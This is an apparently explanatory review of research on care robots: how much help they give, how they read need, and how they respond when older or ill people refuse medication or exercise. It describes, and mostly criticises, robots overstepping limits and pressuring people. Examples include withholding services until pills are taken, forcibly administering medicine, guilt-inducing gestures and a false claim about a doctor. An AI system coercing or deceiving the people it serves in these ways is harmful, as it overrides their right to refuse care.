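To test the first prototype, Wilson and colleagues asked 11 students to sort sweets and make some mistakes on purpose. The students gave their highest ratings to feeling in control, understanding what was happening and feeling responsible for the task. But the students were not really struggling when they made mistakes on request, and Wilson and colleagues acknowledged that the task may have been too easy.

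The next version of the pill-sorting task was harder. Twenty students heard a schedule of appointments read aloud and could not write it down, so they had to sort the pills from memory. Half used the physical robot and half used a simulation of it on a screen. The students liked the robot and the simulation about equally.

Then ten people with early to moderate Parkinson's disease, all able to do the task, tried the physical robot. Three brought a partner or other carer. Both groups rated 19 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

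| Average rating | All 20 students | The 10 students with the physical robot | 10 people with Parkinson's disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| All statements | 3.67 | 3.66 | 2.60 |
| I felt in control | 3.85 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| I felt responsible for completing the task | 4.25 | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| The robot's assistance was correct | 4.30 | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| The robot helped me understand the task | 3.20 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

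The people with Parkinson's disease still felt fairly responsible for the task but did not feel in control of it, which is an unpleasant combination.

Wilson and colleagues did not compare the two groups statistically because the setups differed. The people with Parkinson's disease had a written schedule and a practice round with a research assistant, and a researcher in the next room could step in when the robot failed to notice a glance. These changes should mostly have made things easier, so they are unlikely to explain the lower ratings, although practising with a patient human may have made the robot look worse. The groups were small and differed in age, health and their reasons for caring about pills.

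### Was too little help to blame?

Wilson and colleagues suspect that their design was partly responsible. They had kept help to a minimum to maximise autonomy. This suited students, who rarely needed much help, but the people with Parkinson's disease needed more than the robot gave them. In interviews, seven of the ten wished for more instruction and assistance. One complained that the robot let them know something was wrong without giving enough information, which is what a level 2 hint is meant to do.

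Several other explanations fit the same ratings. Participants complained that the robot spoke too fast and unclearly, and did not repeat itself. A detailed instruction is no more helpful than a vague hint to someone who can't make out the words. The students listened to the same voice but probably had better hearing.

The task was also unfamiliar. Seven of the ten already used a pill box, container or dispenser, and another used paper cups, but they did not normally move their pills to fit appointments. Some could not see at first what the schedule had to do with the pills. The robot helped them get past that confusion. But several people wanted reminders to take their pills rather than help sorting them, and eight mentioned alarms, phones or other technology they knew. Better-chosen hints are unlikely to win over someone who thinks a phone would do the job.

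Technical faults are a weaker explanation for the difference between the groups. They stopped the same proportion of each group from finishing, two of the ten people with Parkinson's disease and four of the twenty students. Smaller faults may still have affected the group with Parkinson's disease more. For example, the robot did not reliably detect when they looked at it, so the researchers added the manual override.

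Too little help probably contributed to the poor ratings, since most participants asked for more. But the study can't show how much it mattered, because nobody used the same robot with more help. Researchers could find out by giving the robot a clear voice and a repeat command, then randomly assigning people to a version that starts with hints or one that starts with plain instructions.

### When hints stop working

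*When minimal assistance is not enough* (Yaddaden, Bier and colleagues, 2026), a study of human therapists, gives a better idea of how often a little help is enough. The researchers analysed videos of 40 older adults preparing a meal for guests. Each had 20 dollars and had to get dressed to go out, walk to the shop, buy the food and cook it. Eight had Alzheimer's disease, 11 had mild cognitive impairment and 21 had no diagnosis. Occupational therapists went with them and gave only the verbal help they thought necessary.

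Thirty-one of the 40 needed verbal help at least once. For 13 people, minimal help was eventually no longer enough to keep them safe or get them any further. The therapist then gave them the answer, told them what to do, pointed out the danger or physically intervened. One woman left butter on a hot pan, and the therapist tried several kinds of prompt before pointing to it and explaining the risk. Another kept crossing roads without checking for traffic, until the therapist put a hand on her shoulder at a busy intersection.

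Minimal help was enough for 27 of the 40 people, which supports starting with little help. But a robot that could only hint would not have given the other 13 enough help. Six of those 13 had no diagnosis, so a designer could not safely set the amount of help from medical records alone.

People also needed different amounts of help at different stages. Of the 17 times that therapists had to switch to more direct help, 12 came while people were carrying out a task rather than planning it or checking the result. A person might plan dinner with almost no help and then need direct instructions while cooking. The medication-sorting robot's single need score would be poorly suited to this, because a high score from one difficulty carries over to the next.

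This evidence has limits. Yaddaden and colleagues recorded what the therapists chose to do, so they can't tell whether a different kind of help would have worked better. One therapist carried out half of the assessments. They also didn't measure whether people felt more in control with less help.

When hints fail, a talking robot should be able to give a plain answer and contact a human. Where there is physical danger, it may also need a connection to other equipment. Yaddaden and colleagues mention a cooking system that turns off the stove after someone repeatedly ignores its prompts.

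### Does matching help to need protect autonomy?

Wilson, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Developing Computational Models of Social Assistance to Guide Socially Assistive Robots*, proposed a principle that covers both too much help and too little. A person's autonomy, they suggest, is inversely proportional to the difference between the help they get and the help they need. If *A* is autonomy, *h* is help and *n* is need, then

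*A* ∝ 1 / |*h* − *n*|

Taken literally, this would make autonomy infinite whenever help exactly matched need, so it works better as a rule of thumb. Autonomy falls as the gap between help and need grows, whether the robot helps too much or too little.

The rule fits the pill-sorting results, since the students got the little help they needed and the people with Parkinson's disease got less than they needed. But this is weak evidence for the rule unless researchers measure need separately, because otherwise they can attribute any bad rating to a mismatch between help and need after the fact.

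The rule also treats giving one level too much help and one level too little as equally bad. A proud man may mind an unnecessary instruction far more than a missing one, while someone sorting blood thinners may prefer too much instruction to too little.

Its biggest gap is that it leaves out what the person wants. A robot can work out from someone's needs what help would be useful, but not whether they would welcome it. A robot that followed this approach would constantly coach the woman with the tremor, even though she has turned coaching down.

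Wilson and colleagues consider the person's goals in a separate part of their proposal. They point out that someone who starts to need more help may simply have lost interest in the task. A robot that mistook boredom for difficulty would respond with increasingly detailed instructions.

They also consider a person who puts the morning pills in the afternoon compartments. If the prescription allows this, the robot may be able to change its goal to match. Otherwise, it should tell the person that its plan differs from theirs. This is a sensible way to handle different goals, as long as the robot does not treat every unusual choice as an error.

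Wilson and colleagues predicted that people would feel more autonomous when help matched their need, but they left the test for later work.

### The Assist architecture

The medication-sorting robot relied on a large set of rules for one task. Its decision tree grew from 39 nodes in the first prototype to 2,097 in the second. Wilson's later Assist architecture aims to be more flexible. It estimates the person's need for help from how they speak and look, works out hints from a plan, takes preferences into account and explains its advice.

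#### Reading need from speech and gaze

Assist distinguishes five levels of need. At the lowest, which Wilson calls flow, the person is absorbed in the task and the robot should not interrupt. At the second, hesitation, the person may have lost their flow but may not need help yet. At the third, they want to check that they have done something correctly. At the fourth, they are looking for information but may still find it themselves. At the fifth, they realise that the robot may be the best place to get it.

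The robot looks for two patterns of gaze. A person may look up from the task at the robot, apparently to get its attention, or glance back and forth between the task and the robot to see if the last step was right. Waiting for these patterns protects autonomy by giving people a chance to work things out before the robot speaks. They also don't have to ask for help aloud, which some people are too shy to do.

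In *Supporting User Autonomy with Multimodal Fusion*, Reneau and Wilson (2020) tested whether software could use speech, gaze and task progress to tell when a person needed help. They used 16 recordings of people sorting pills with a robot, in which three annotators had marked the moments when the person seemed to need help. A program that detected spoken keywords caught only 4% of those moments. Two programs that each detected a different gaze pattern caught 10% and 12%, and one that tracked progress in the task caught 44%.

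Combining all four worked much better. Reneau and Wilson measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a program catches more real cases and raises fewer false alarms. The best single program scored 0.52 and the best combination scored 0.82.

The higher figure probably overstates how well the method would work with someone the robot has never met. Reneau and Wilson mixed the events from all the recordings before dividing them into training and test sets. The best combination also used 47 events at a time, so it was often tested on almost the same stretch of a recording it had trained on. The same method scored 0.63 when it used one event at a time.

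The annotators judged when the person appeared to need help, but nobody asked the person. Software trained on these labels learns when an onlooker would want to help, which may be sooner than the person would like.

#### Hints from a plan

After estimating need, Assist works out the remaining steps of the task and bases its hint on the first one. It then chooses among the same four kinds of help as the earlier robot. It can encourage a person who only wants reassurance, or be more direct if the person asks for information.

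Planning also lets a robot adapt to different ways of working. One person may sort all the vitamins before opening the next bottle, while another fills Monday completely before moving on to Tuesday. Wilson and colleagues had recommended planning after the Parkinson's study because their robot could follow only one fixed procedure.

#### Preferences and explanations

*A Knowledge Driven Approach to Adaptive Assistance Using Preference Reasoning and Explanation* (Wilson, Gilpin and Rabkina, 2020) treats a person's preference as a constraint on the plan, so it can change the next step and therefore the robot's hint. In one example, a person has to take levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, before physical activity, and has physical therapy at one o'clock on Wednesday. If they like to take the pill a few hours ahead, the robot suggests the Wednesday morning compartment of the pillbox. If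 they prefer to take it just before the session, the robot suggests a later compartment.

This gives people more say over how they do the task, but only within the choices the designers anticipated. The preferences in this system cover where particular pills go and the order in which to sort them, so a person can't use them to ask for fewer hints.

Explanations are meant to let people judge the robot's advice before they follow it, so they don't have to obey or ignore it without knowing the reason. When someone asks why it suggests taking a pill in the morning, the robot can mention the physical therapy appointment and the preference it relied on. If the appointment has moved to Thursday, the person can see that the advice is out of date.

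Assist is still mostly a proposal. In the 2020 demonstration, the parts worked separately on one example, but Wilson and colleagues had not fully connected them. The program's explanation was a string of logical statements rather than the friendly sentence they imagined a robot saying. They had not run a user study, and they left learning from people's corrections to future work.

Wilson's 2022 description of Assist reports no trial with users either, and Wilson acknowledges that the field still needs ways to measure whether such a design supports autonomy. There is some evidence that software can detect apparent need, but these papers offer no evidence that people feel or become more autonomous with Assist.

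### Letting people set the amount of help

After the Parkinson's study, Wilson and colleagues wanted a robot that could follow commands to repeat itself, change its volume or point at a mistake. Keyword matching made this difficult, but large language models, the technology behind current chatbots, can understand such requests in ordinary speech. A man who is tired of hints could say "just tell me where it goes" and get a direct answer, regardless of how much help the robot estimates he needs.

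A robot that converses better still has to decide how much help to offer. In *Tackling the Scaffolding Paradox*, Zhang, He and Santos (2026) connected a small robot, Misty II, to an OpenAI speech model to coach anxious students for job interviews. Eight students completed three weekly sessions.

In the first week, an empathetic version made students feel safe, but they wanted more coaching. In the second week, they chose whether to get feedback after every answer or at the end. Immediate feedback was clearer but broke up the conversation, while delayed feedback felt more like a real interview but was too vague to act on.

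In the third week, Zhang and colleagues let students decide during the interview whether they wanted feedback. Students described this version as more collaborative and less overwhelming. Their social and communication anxiety about interviews had also fallen since the first session.

It is hard to know how much of this came from having control, because the students had already practised in two earlier sessions and there was no comparison group. They were also healthy young people preparing for interviews, and such results can carry over poorly to care, as the switch from the students to the people with Parkinson's disease shows. The idea is still worth trying in care, because the robot could ask people some of what it would otherwise have to guess.

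Asking people whether they want help also has drawbacks. Someone with a failing memory may not realise that they need it, and a robot that asks permission before every hint could become as annoying as one that never stops hinting.

Lee, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Equitable Robotic Furnishing Agents for Aging-in-Place*, explored this balance with four older adults in South Korea. The researchers proposed adding a language model to a robotic cabinet and cart, which would find things, carry objects and remind people about medication. The participants watched videos of the existing machines and discussed how the new versions should behave.

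The four participants welcomed unprompted help when their hands were full or when it was time for medication. In other situations, they preferred to ask for help. They also wanted the robot to check with them before it closed a drawer or moved. Because the study was so small and participants had no working version to try, it suggests what some people want but doesn't show that the design works.

Letting people choose how the robot helps with each task may be a better starting point than using a single need score for everything. For example, a person could let the robot speak first about pills but have it wait for a request when they are cooking. They might choose plain instructions for a new prescription and hints for the vitamins they have sorted for years. The robot would still have to notice when someone is stuck, but it would use its estimate of their need to decide what to offer within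 limits that the person has set and can change at any time.

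## What should a robot do when the person says no?

Someone who has chosen how a robot should help will still refuse that help on some days. Suppose a man with heart failure has asked a robot to remind him at eight every morning to take his water tablet, which stops fluid building up in his body by making him pass more urine. One morning he says no because he is catching a bus to his sister's house and the bus has no toilet.

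Missing one tablet will probably do the person little harm, and he may be able to take it when he gets home, but missing a week of tablets could put him in hospital. The robot may hear only "no" each morning, because few people tell a pill reminder why they are refusing.

### Six possible responses

The robot could respond in at least six ways, which run roughly from the least intrusive to the most.

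| Response | What the robot does about the tablet |
|---|---|
| Accept | Says "all right" and drops the subject until tomorrow |
| Ask once more | Repeats the reminder before he leaves |
| Give a reason | Mentions what the tablet does and what missing it could mean |
| Offer an alternative | Asks whether he would like a reminder when he gets home |
| Tell a carer | Sends a message to his nurse or his daughter |
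| Withhold other services | Won't phone his sister for him until he takes it |

The order can change with the person. A reason may bother him less than a second request, because it gives him something new to consider, whereas a robot that just repeats itself treats his first answer as if it didn't count. The alternative may be what he wanted all along if he objects only to taking the tablet at eight o'clock. The same offer would irritate a man who had decided to stop the drug altogether. The robot could find out whether he objects to the time or the drug by asking a short question, such as "later, or not today?"

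He may also be refusing the robot itself. If he tells it to go away, it should accept this and leave the room rather than stay to offer alternatives.

Telling a carer about a refusal is a bigger step, because other people may then act on it. The person might be glad for his nurse to know but furious if his daughter found out. Routine reports raise wider questions of control, but even a single message can determine how his evening goes.

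Withholding other services is the worst of the six. Amanda and Noel Sharkey, who write about the ethics of care robots, give the example of a robot that does nothing else until the person has taken their medicine. Such a robot would have the most power over the people who depend on it most. A man who can't reach his own phone, for example, may swallow the tablet just to speak to his sister. The robot could then record the dose as taken without anyone learning about the bus.

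### May a robot disobey for the person's own good?

Bedaf, Draper and colleagues (2016), in *Can a service robot which supports independent living of older people disobey a command?*, put a milder version of this threat to 21 focus groups in the Netherlands, the United Kingdom and France. The 122 participants were 55 older people, 30 informal carers and 37 care professionals.

The groups discussed Marie, a fictional 78-year-old woman who needs to move about because she has leg ulcers. Several times a day, her robot suggests that they walk to the window together, and she ignores the suggestion. She also has the robot fetch her water, although her nurse wants her to go to the kitchen and let the robot carry the drink back. When the nurse asks, Marie claims to be moving more. The researchers wanted to know whether the robot could refuse to fetch the drink so that she would have to get up.

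Most of the older participants thought Marie should stay in control, even if she made bad decisions. One in France thought that if older people "say 'no' it should be 'no'". Carers and professionals largely agreed, though both made an exception for people with cognitive impairments. Some professionals would also have let the robot override a person's wishes to keep them safe.

Safety was also a reason not to withhold the drink. Several participants worried that Marie would go without and become dehydrated. Bedaf and colleagues concluded that the robot would eventually have to fetch it. Refusing would then achieve little, because Marie can learn to wait until the robot fetches the drink. It would also leave her thirsty on a day when she really can't get up.

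The robot's argument has some merit. Some professionals had seen clients stop doing things for themselves because a carer was there to do them, and they expected the same with a robot. Marie could lose the ability to reach her kitchen. But the robot can warn her of this, offer to walk with her, and still bring the water if she declines.

Many participants also assumed that Marie had agreed to have the robot and should therefore cooperate with it. One older person compared ignoring it to visiting a doctor and then not taking the medicine. But patients do turn down prescriptions after consulting a doctor, so the comparison also supports Marie's refusal. Agreeing to live with a robot is too general a decision to settle whether she should cooperate on a particular afternoon. A specific agreement would carry more weight. For example, Marie might ask the robot to be stubborn about walks before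 lunch, and choose a phrase that makes it stop.

Some informal carers suggested giving the robot to somebody else if Marie didn't make good use of it. A health service with few robots might have to do that. But if it did so because she refused to walk, she would lose her drinks and medication reminders as a penalty, much as she would with the Sharkeys' robot.

The participants were discussing an imaginary case, and none of them had lived with a machine that refused to bring them water. Most had already taken part in the project that was developing the robot.

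### How many times may it ask?

Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings*, studied a more ordinary refusal. They held interviews and focus groups at a nursing home about a robot that would remind residents of therapy sessions and walk them there. The 23 participants were five residents, eight caregivers, five therapists, three relatives and two bystanders.

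All the groups agreed that a resident could refuse to go, but every group except the residents wanted the robot to try to motivate the person before accepting the refusal. Zhong and Schmiedel think the tension between choice and care resolves itself here because everyone put the resident's choice first. That seems too quick, because the groups still disagreed about how much persuasion a resident should have to listen to before the robot accepts a refusal, and only the residents would be subject to it.

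One of the therapists said that staff "always try to motivate the residents at least twice". The therapist added that the skill lies in noticing whether someone is still deciding or has made up their mind, and doubted that a robot could pick up such nuances. If the therapist is right, a designer who programs two attempts for everybody leaves out that skill. A resident who is wavering may welcome a second attempt, but for one who has firmly said no, it is the start of nagging. Unless a resident has asked for more persuasion, one follow-up that adds something new is a reasonable limit.

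Safety was harder to agree on. Some residents wanted to walk back to their rooms alone after therapy. One did not want to order the robot around, and another worried about burdening it. A caregiver objected that some residents cannot judge the danger and might have an accident where staff would not find them. In such cases, the caregiver said, "safety comes first". Zhong and Schmiedel recommend looking for designs that protect safety and the resident's sense of independence. For instance, the robot might let a resident set off alone and, if she agrees, tell staff when to expect her. This would not always satisfy the caregiver, but it would avoid treating every resident as if she had the highest risk of falling.

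### Does it matter who owns the robot?

People can also go against medical advice by asking for something. The Open Roboethics Initiative, a think tank, polled people online about two such requests, and Robohub's *Should a care robot bring an alcoholic a drink* (2015) reports on the 325 responses. Emma, who is 68 and an alcoholic, can't fetch things for herself and tells her robot to bring her a drink. Jack, who is 42, severely obese and partly paralysed by a stroke, asks his robot for junk food. Their doctors have advised against both.

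More than three-quarters of respondents thought the robot should obey at least some of the time if the patient owned it, but fewer than half thought so if someone else owned it. Yet when asked directly whether ownership should affect the robot's decision, respondents split evenly.

Ownership is a poor reason to override a refusal, though it understandably influences people. A robot that Emma bought seems like her own kettle, while one from the hospital seems more like a visiting nurse. An owner may reasonably decide what jobs a robot is for, and a hospital need not supply one that serves whisky. But the man with the water tablet has the same right to refuse the tablet whether he bought the robot or his health service lent it to him. If that right depended on buying the robot, people who couldn't afford one would have less control over their own treatment.

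The poll can't show how widespread these views are, because its respondents chose to answer an online survey. Their comments are at least as useful as the percentages. One respondent suggested that the robot refuse once or twice and then obey. This respects the person's final answer, but Emma would soon learn that asking three times is enough. Another wanted the patient and doctor to go through the programming together, which would settle some of these arguments before Emma asks for a drink.

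### When a nurse overrides the refusal

*Moral psychology of nursing robots* (Laakasuo, Palomäki and colleagues) uses forced medication to test whether people judge robots and humans by the same standard. Forcing someone to take medication is the plainest way of ignoring a refusal, though a robot that only talks can't do it.

Their participants read a story set in 2035. A patient refuses medication, and a doctor has ordered a nurse to make sure the patient takes it. The nurse, who is human in some versions and a robot in others, has information suggesting that the patient doesn't absolutely need it. The nurse then either medicates the patient by force or leaves the patient alone. Participants rated the decision on ten statements, including whether it was morally right and whether it was inhumane, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 1 to 7.

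| Where | People | What else varied | How far the robot scored below the human for using force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library in Espoo, Finland | 135 | Nothing | 0.97 points |
| Online | 981 | Whether the nurse was good at the job | 0.58 if competent, 0.68 if incompetent |
| Library in Helsinki | 268 | Whether the patient died the next day | 0.56 if the patient lived, 0.70 if the patient died |
| Online | 500 | Whether the doctor was a human or an AI | Significantly lower overall |

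When the nurse respected the refusal, participants never judged the robot more harshly than the human. They generally preferred a nurse who disobeyed the doctor to one who used force, but they rated an incompetent human nurse slightly higher for following the order, perhaps because they did not trust such a nurse to know better than the doctor.

Laakasuo and colleagues also read the forced version of the story to 30 residents of nine Finnish care homes, whose average age was 80. The residents usually reacted with aversion and fear. Many were so troubled by the patient's loss of control that they forgot there was a robot in the story. Some thought force would be worse from a human nurse, because the nurse would know what they were doing. But many felt a human could at least explain the order or check it with the doctor.

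This fits Liedo's argument, taken from Ho, that overriding someone for their own good requires a relationship that a robot doesn't have. It also suggests that a doctor's instructions don't excuse the robot. The evidence is weaker for medicines that people urgently need. The patient in the story could manage without the medicine, and someone who condemns the robot there might feel differently if the medicine were insulin.

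In a smaller study, *Older Adults' Medication Management in the Home*, Prakash, Beer and colleagues had a robot hand a medicine bottle to 12 people aged 68 to 79 who lived independently. The participants preferred a robot to a human for reminders, but a human for deciding which medication to take and for giving it to them. At eight o'clock the man needs only a reminder, but if he keeps refusing, there may be a decision to make about his medication, and a person should discuss with him whether the tablet still suits him.

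### Weighing duties with numbers

A designer still has to turn all this into a program, and Michael Anderson, a computer scientist, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher, made one of the first attempts. They put their program on a Nao, the small humanoid robot that Wilson and colleagues later used for pill sorting. In Scientific American, they described the robot as using an ethical principle to decide how often to remind a patient to take medication.

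The robot has three duties: to let the patient benefit from the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy. Philosophers call these prima facie duties, meaning that each one holds unless another outweighs it. According to UConn Today, a computer discovered the principle for weighing them. The Andersons gave a learning program cases on which ethicists agreed, and the program produced a principle that fitted the ethicists' answers.

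A doctor or other overseer first tells the robot when the medicine is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good taking it could do, and how long it would take for the harm to occur and the benefit to disappear. The robot uses this information to calculate how far each duty is satisfied or violated, and recalculates as time passes. The blog Moral Machines (2010) explains that the robot reminds the patient once these levels mean that, under its principle, reminding is better than staying silent, and that it notifies the overseer only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

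The robot has little reason to interfere when a patient refuses a painkiller they can safely skip, because the duty to prevent harm barely grows. When going without a drug soon becomes dangerous, that duty grows by the hour until it outweighs the duty to leave the patient alone.

The numbers also show how intrusive the designers considered each action. In an example from a later version with more duties, the Andersons scored a reminder at 0 for respecting autonomy, a warning at −1 and notifying a doctor at −2. Anyone who thinks notifying a doctor is much more intrusive than that, or hardly intrusive at all, can see which figure to dispute.

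A strength of this design is that the robot's last resort is to tell someone. It never forces the medicine on the patient or punishes them for refusing. But the robot can't determine from its own calculations whether −2 is the right value for a particular patient.

### Rules with exceptions

Another approach is to write rules in ordinary language and keep adding exceptions. Its standard example is a robot that helps someone get dressed. The designers begin with the rule that the robot opens the curtains when the user tells it to. They then ask carers, lawyers, users and others what could go wrong. The user might be undressed, so they add an exception that the robot then keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But being refused might upset the user, so they add another exception that the robot opens the curtains after all if the user is highly distressed.

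The method makes designers look for problems before the robot encounters them, and a nurse can read the result and object to it. Its inventors accept that the list of exceptions will never be complete.

Even so, the curtain rule is awkward because the robot protects the user's privacy from her own decision. It will open the curtains if she becomes distressed enough, but not if she knows she is undressed and calmly wants some daylight. It would be simpler for the robot to remind her that she is undressed and that the window faces the street, then open the curtains if she still wants it to.

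In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) apply the method to a user who refuses medicine and describe four situations.

| Medicine | What the robot does after a refusal |
|---|---|
| Critical, high urgency | Administers it and calls support immediately |
| Critical, moderate or low urgency | Waits two hours, then administers it and calls support |
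| Not critical | Leaves it and counts the refusal |
| Not critical, tenth refusal in a row | Calls support and restarts the count |

The last two rows treat refusal sensibly, at least in outline. The first two are harder to defend because they depend on how important the medicine is, not on whether the person understands what refusing it means. A competent adult has the right to refuse even insulin. The rules also leave unclear what "administer" means if the person keeps saying no. The obvious interpretation is that the robot gives the medicine by force, which would appall most people in Laakasuo's experiments. Calling for support is a much better response to a dangerous refusal, because a human can come, find out what is wrong and try to persuade the person.

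Townsend and colleagues think people should make the moral choice and the robot should only carry it out. They suggest that those people imagine not knowing whether they will be the patient, a test borrowed from the philosopher John Rawls. Their own four rules are an illustration rather than a considered policy. The researchers don't claim that the rules give the morally correct answer, and they leave consultation with doctors, nurses and carers to future work.

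Translating rules into code brings further risks. In the table, a critical medicine of moderate urgency can wait two hours. The code that Townsend and colleagues print allows this delay only for low urgency, so the robot would have to act within a minute. The code also specifies acting *within* two hours, which would allow the robot to act at once, whereas the written rule requires it to wait two hours first. These small differences determine whether the person refusing has any time to change their mind.

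Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the medicine rules, describe a process in which designers specify what the robot can do, collect the rules, check that they are well formed, and revise them. These checks are useful, but they would probably not catch this slip, because both versions are well formed and only the people who wrote them know which one they meant.

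### The water tablet in both programs

The man with the bus to catch can now say no to both robots.

The Andersons' robot would first need figures from a doctor. If the doctor enters the harm from missing one tablet, which is slight, the robot may remind him again and will then leave him alone, which is suitable for today. But if he refuses every day for a week and the robot starts afresh each morning, it may never have reason to notify anyone. If the doctor instead enters the harm from a week without tablets, the robot might notify someone over a single bus trip. The doctor has to decide which of these harms the figure measures before the robot can use it.

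Townsend's robot would need to be told whether the tablet is critical. If someone has marked it as not critical, the robot leaves the man alone today and counts one refusal. It calls support on the tenth refusal in a row, which may be far too late for a man with heart failure. If he skips every second tablet, he will never reach ten. If someone has marked the tablet as critical but the urgency as low, the robot waits two hours before trying to administer it and calling for help, but he will be on the bus by then.

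Designers could repair both programs by giving the Andersons' robot a memory of earlier refusals and lowering Townsend's limit from ten to three. But choosing three is also a medical judgement about this man. His nurse might choose two in a hot week or five when his weight is steady.

A robot with a current language model could improve on both programs by understanding him if he mentioned the bus and explaining why seven missed tablets matter more than one. It might well suggest the right number too. But it would have no authority to decide how much risk he should run for a comfortable journey, or whether to tell his daughter. Those decisions are his as long as he is able to make them, and if his ability is in doubt, a person has to assess it.

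He can make some of these decisions in advance. He and his nurse might agree that the robot will offer a later reminder whenever he refuses, will message the nurse after two missed days, and will not tell his daughter. The nurse would then ring him on the third morning to ask why he had missed his tablets. He might have had another bus to catch, or he might be tired of planning his days around toilets, in which case the nurse could talk to his doctor about a different tablet or a different time.

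## When does encouragement become pressure?

A robot can accept every refusal and still pressure people through the way it asks. The man who hopes to dance at his granddaughter's wedding asked for a daily walk, but some mornings he would rather stay in his chair. A robot that says nothing on those mornings doesn't help him. But if it makes staying in the chair unpleasant enough, his agreement to walk no longer shows what he wants.

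In Scientific American's *To Better Persuade a Human, a Robot Should Use This Trick*, Shane Saunderson, a robotics researcher at the University of Toronto, describes how care staff already persuade residents. When a resident refuses a meal or medication, a carer may spend 10 to 20 minutes explaining why it matters. Saunderson concludes that robots will need to be persuasive if they take on such tasks. That seems right, but some ways of persuading people are much worse than others.

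### Four tests and four lines about a walk

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which avoids that scrutiny by deceiving them. This distinction covers lies, but not a robot that sighs when someone turns it down, because a sigh offers no reason and states nothing false.

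In *Do Socially Assistive Robots Compromise our Moral Autonomy?*, Huber, Lammer and Vincze object to robots that win acceptance by triggering emotional attachment. Users don't know about the mechanisms that create the attachment, and these mechanisms may make it hard for them to decide against the robot.

Their objection suggests asking whether the person could see the influence and easily decline it. Formosa's points about authentic choices and companies' profits suggest also asking whether the person would endorse the influence on reflection and whose interest it serves. The comparison below covers four things a robot might do about the walk.

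| What the robot does | Could he see the influence? | Would he endorse it? | Can he easily decline? | Whose interest does it serve? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives a reason: regular walks should help him last a whole dance | Yes | Probably, since dancing is his goal | Yes | His |
| Reminds him that it is ten o'clock, his usual time | Yes | Yes, if he asked for reminders | Yes, if he can dismiss them or turn them off | His |
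| Lowers its head and says it was looking forward to the walk | Only partly | Perhaps, if he likes that sort of thing | Less easily, because he may feel guilty | His, or that of a company that wants him attached |
| Says falsely that his doctor will end the programme if he misses today | No | Almost certainly not | No, because refusing seems to cost him the programme | Possibly his |

A robot can fairly encourage a man to take a walk by giving him a reason, as long as the reason is true and the robot doesn't hide reasons against going, such as the effect of a long walk on his bad knee. This is harder to defend if the robot has ten reasons and offers a new one each time he refuses.

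Whether a reminder feels like pressure depends partly on who controls it. *Autonomy for Older Adult-Agent Interaction* (An, 2025) reviews studies in which some older adults liked exercise reminders but insisted on being able to turn them off. They also wanted to adjust such features to avoid feeling monitored or pressured.

The show of disappointment is harder to judge. The man can see the robot's head drop, but he may not realise that a designer chose the gesture because it makes refusing uncomfortable. He would learn from a friend's disappointment that somebody had wanted his company, but he learns nothing like that from the robot's drooping head. Still, some people ask their friends to shame them into going to the gym, and he might enjoy the same treatment from a machine. If he asks for it and can cancel it, there is little to object to. If he hasn't asked for it, designers should leave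 it out.

The false claim works only if he believes it. It might serve his interest as well as the honest reason, since he gets the same exercise either way. So a good purpose can't make up for failing the other tests. If it could, any paternalism that worked would be permitted. But purpose is still worth checking. Suppose a clinic earns a fee for each recorded walk and sets the robot to remind him every day, even when he has a cold. Each reminder may be honest and easy to dismiss, yet he might think less of it if he knew about the fee.

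It is hard to test whether someone endorses a robot's encouragement, because people change their minds. A man who asks on Sunday to be encouraged to walk may resent it on a wet Tuesday. One remedy is to play him some sample lines when he isn't deciding whether to walk and let him rule out any he dislikes. His choices on Sunday can then justify a cheerful reminder on Tuesday, but they don't justify ignoring his answer to it.

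### How hard is it to refuse a robot?

Cormier, Newman and colleagues (2013) at the University of Manitoba tested how people respond when a robot keeps insisting. Their study, *Would You Do as a Robot Commands?*, adapted Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which an experimenter pressed people to give another person electric shocks. Participants in the robot study instead did a harmless but extremely dull task, changing the endings of file names from .jpg to .png for up to 80 minutes.

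Two of the researchers describe the procedure in the World Economic Forum's *Can robots be managers, too?* (2014). The experimenter was a 27-year-old actor in a lab coat for half the participants and a small Nao robot with a child-like voice for the rest. When someone tried to quit, the experimenter asked them to continue because the team needed more data. If they insisted, the experimenter used more demanding prods, finally telling them that the experiment required them to continue. If they gave in and later tried to quit again, the experimenter started the prods from the beginning.

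With the human experimenter, 86% of people kept renaming files to the end, compared with 46% with the robot. People argued with the robot and proposed compromises. Some said afterwards that they had thought it might be broken but had continued anyway.

The researchers had told everyone three times that they could leave whenever they liked. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, the instructions included the words "you are in control". A formal right to stop therefore didn't make stopping easy. Likewise, a care robot whose manual says that the user can always say no passes the test of easy refusal only if it also stops asking after the user refuses.

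Some of the robot's authority may have come from the people behind it. A hidden operator controlled it from the next room, and the researchers noted that participants might see a person, rather than the robot, as the authority. Some may have wanted to help the scientists. A patient could feel similar pressure from a robot provided by the hospital, especially if they fear that refusing its exercises will annoy the physiotherapist.

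Later work supports this concern. *Please Continue, We Need More Data* (Geiskkovitch, Seo and colleagues, 2016) compared the robot with a human, with a robot that participants knew was remote-controlled, and with robots that had different bodies. About half of participants continued for a robot after saying they wanted to stop. The researchers did not find that the robot's body or apparent autonomy made a difference, and they suggest that its perceived authority may matter more. If so, a small, cute robot won't necessarily be easy to refuse. Introducing it as the person's own robot rather than the doctor's might help more.

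The coaching experiment in *Robot Authority in Human-Robot Teaming* (2021) was a little closer to what an exercise robot does. People practised spotting hostile vehicles in blurry radar images, and whenever someone asked to stop, a coach urged them to continue. The coach was a human, a Nao or a modified Roomba, either in the room or on live video. The first study analysed 60 people, ten for each combination, with an average age of about 21. A second study added a larger robot and recruited people used to a strict chain of command. In both studies, people complied with a robot's requests for up to 11 minutes, but they complied more with a human. How human the robot looked and whether it was in the room had only weak effects.

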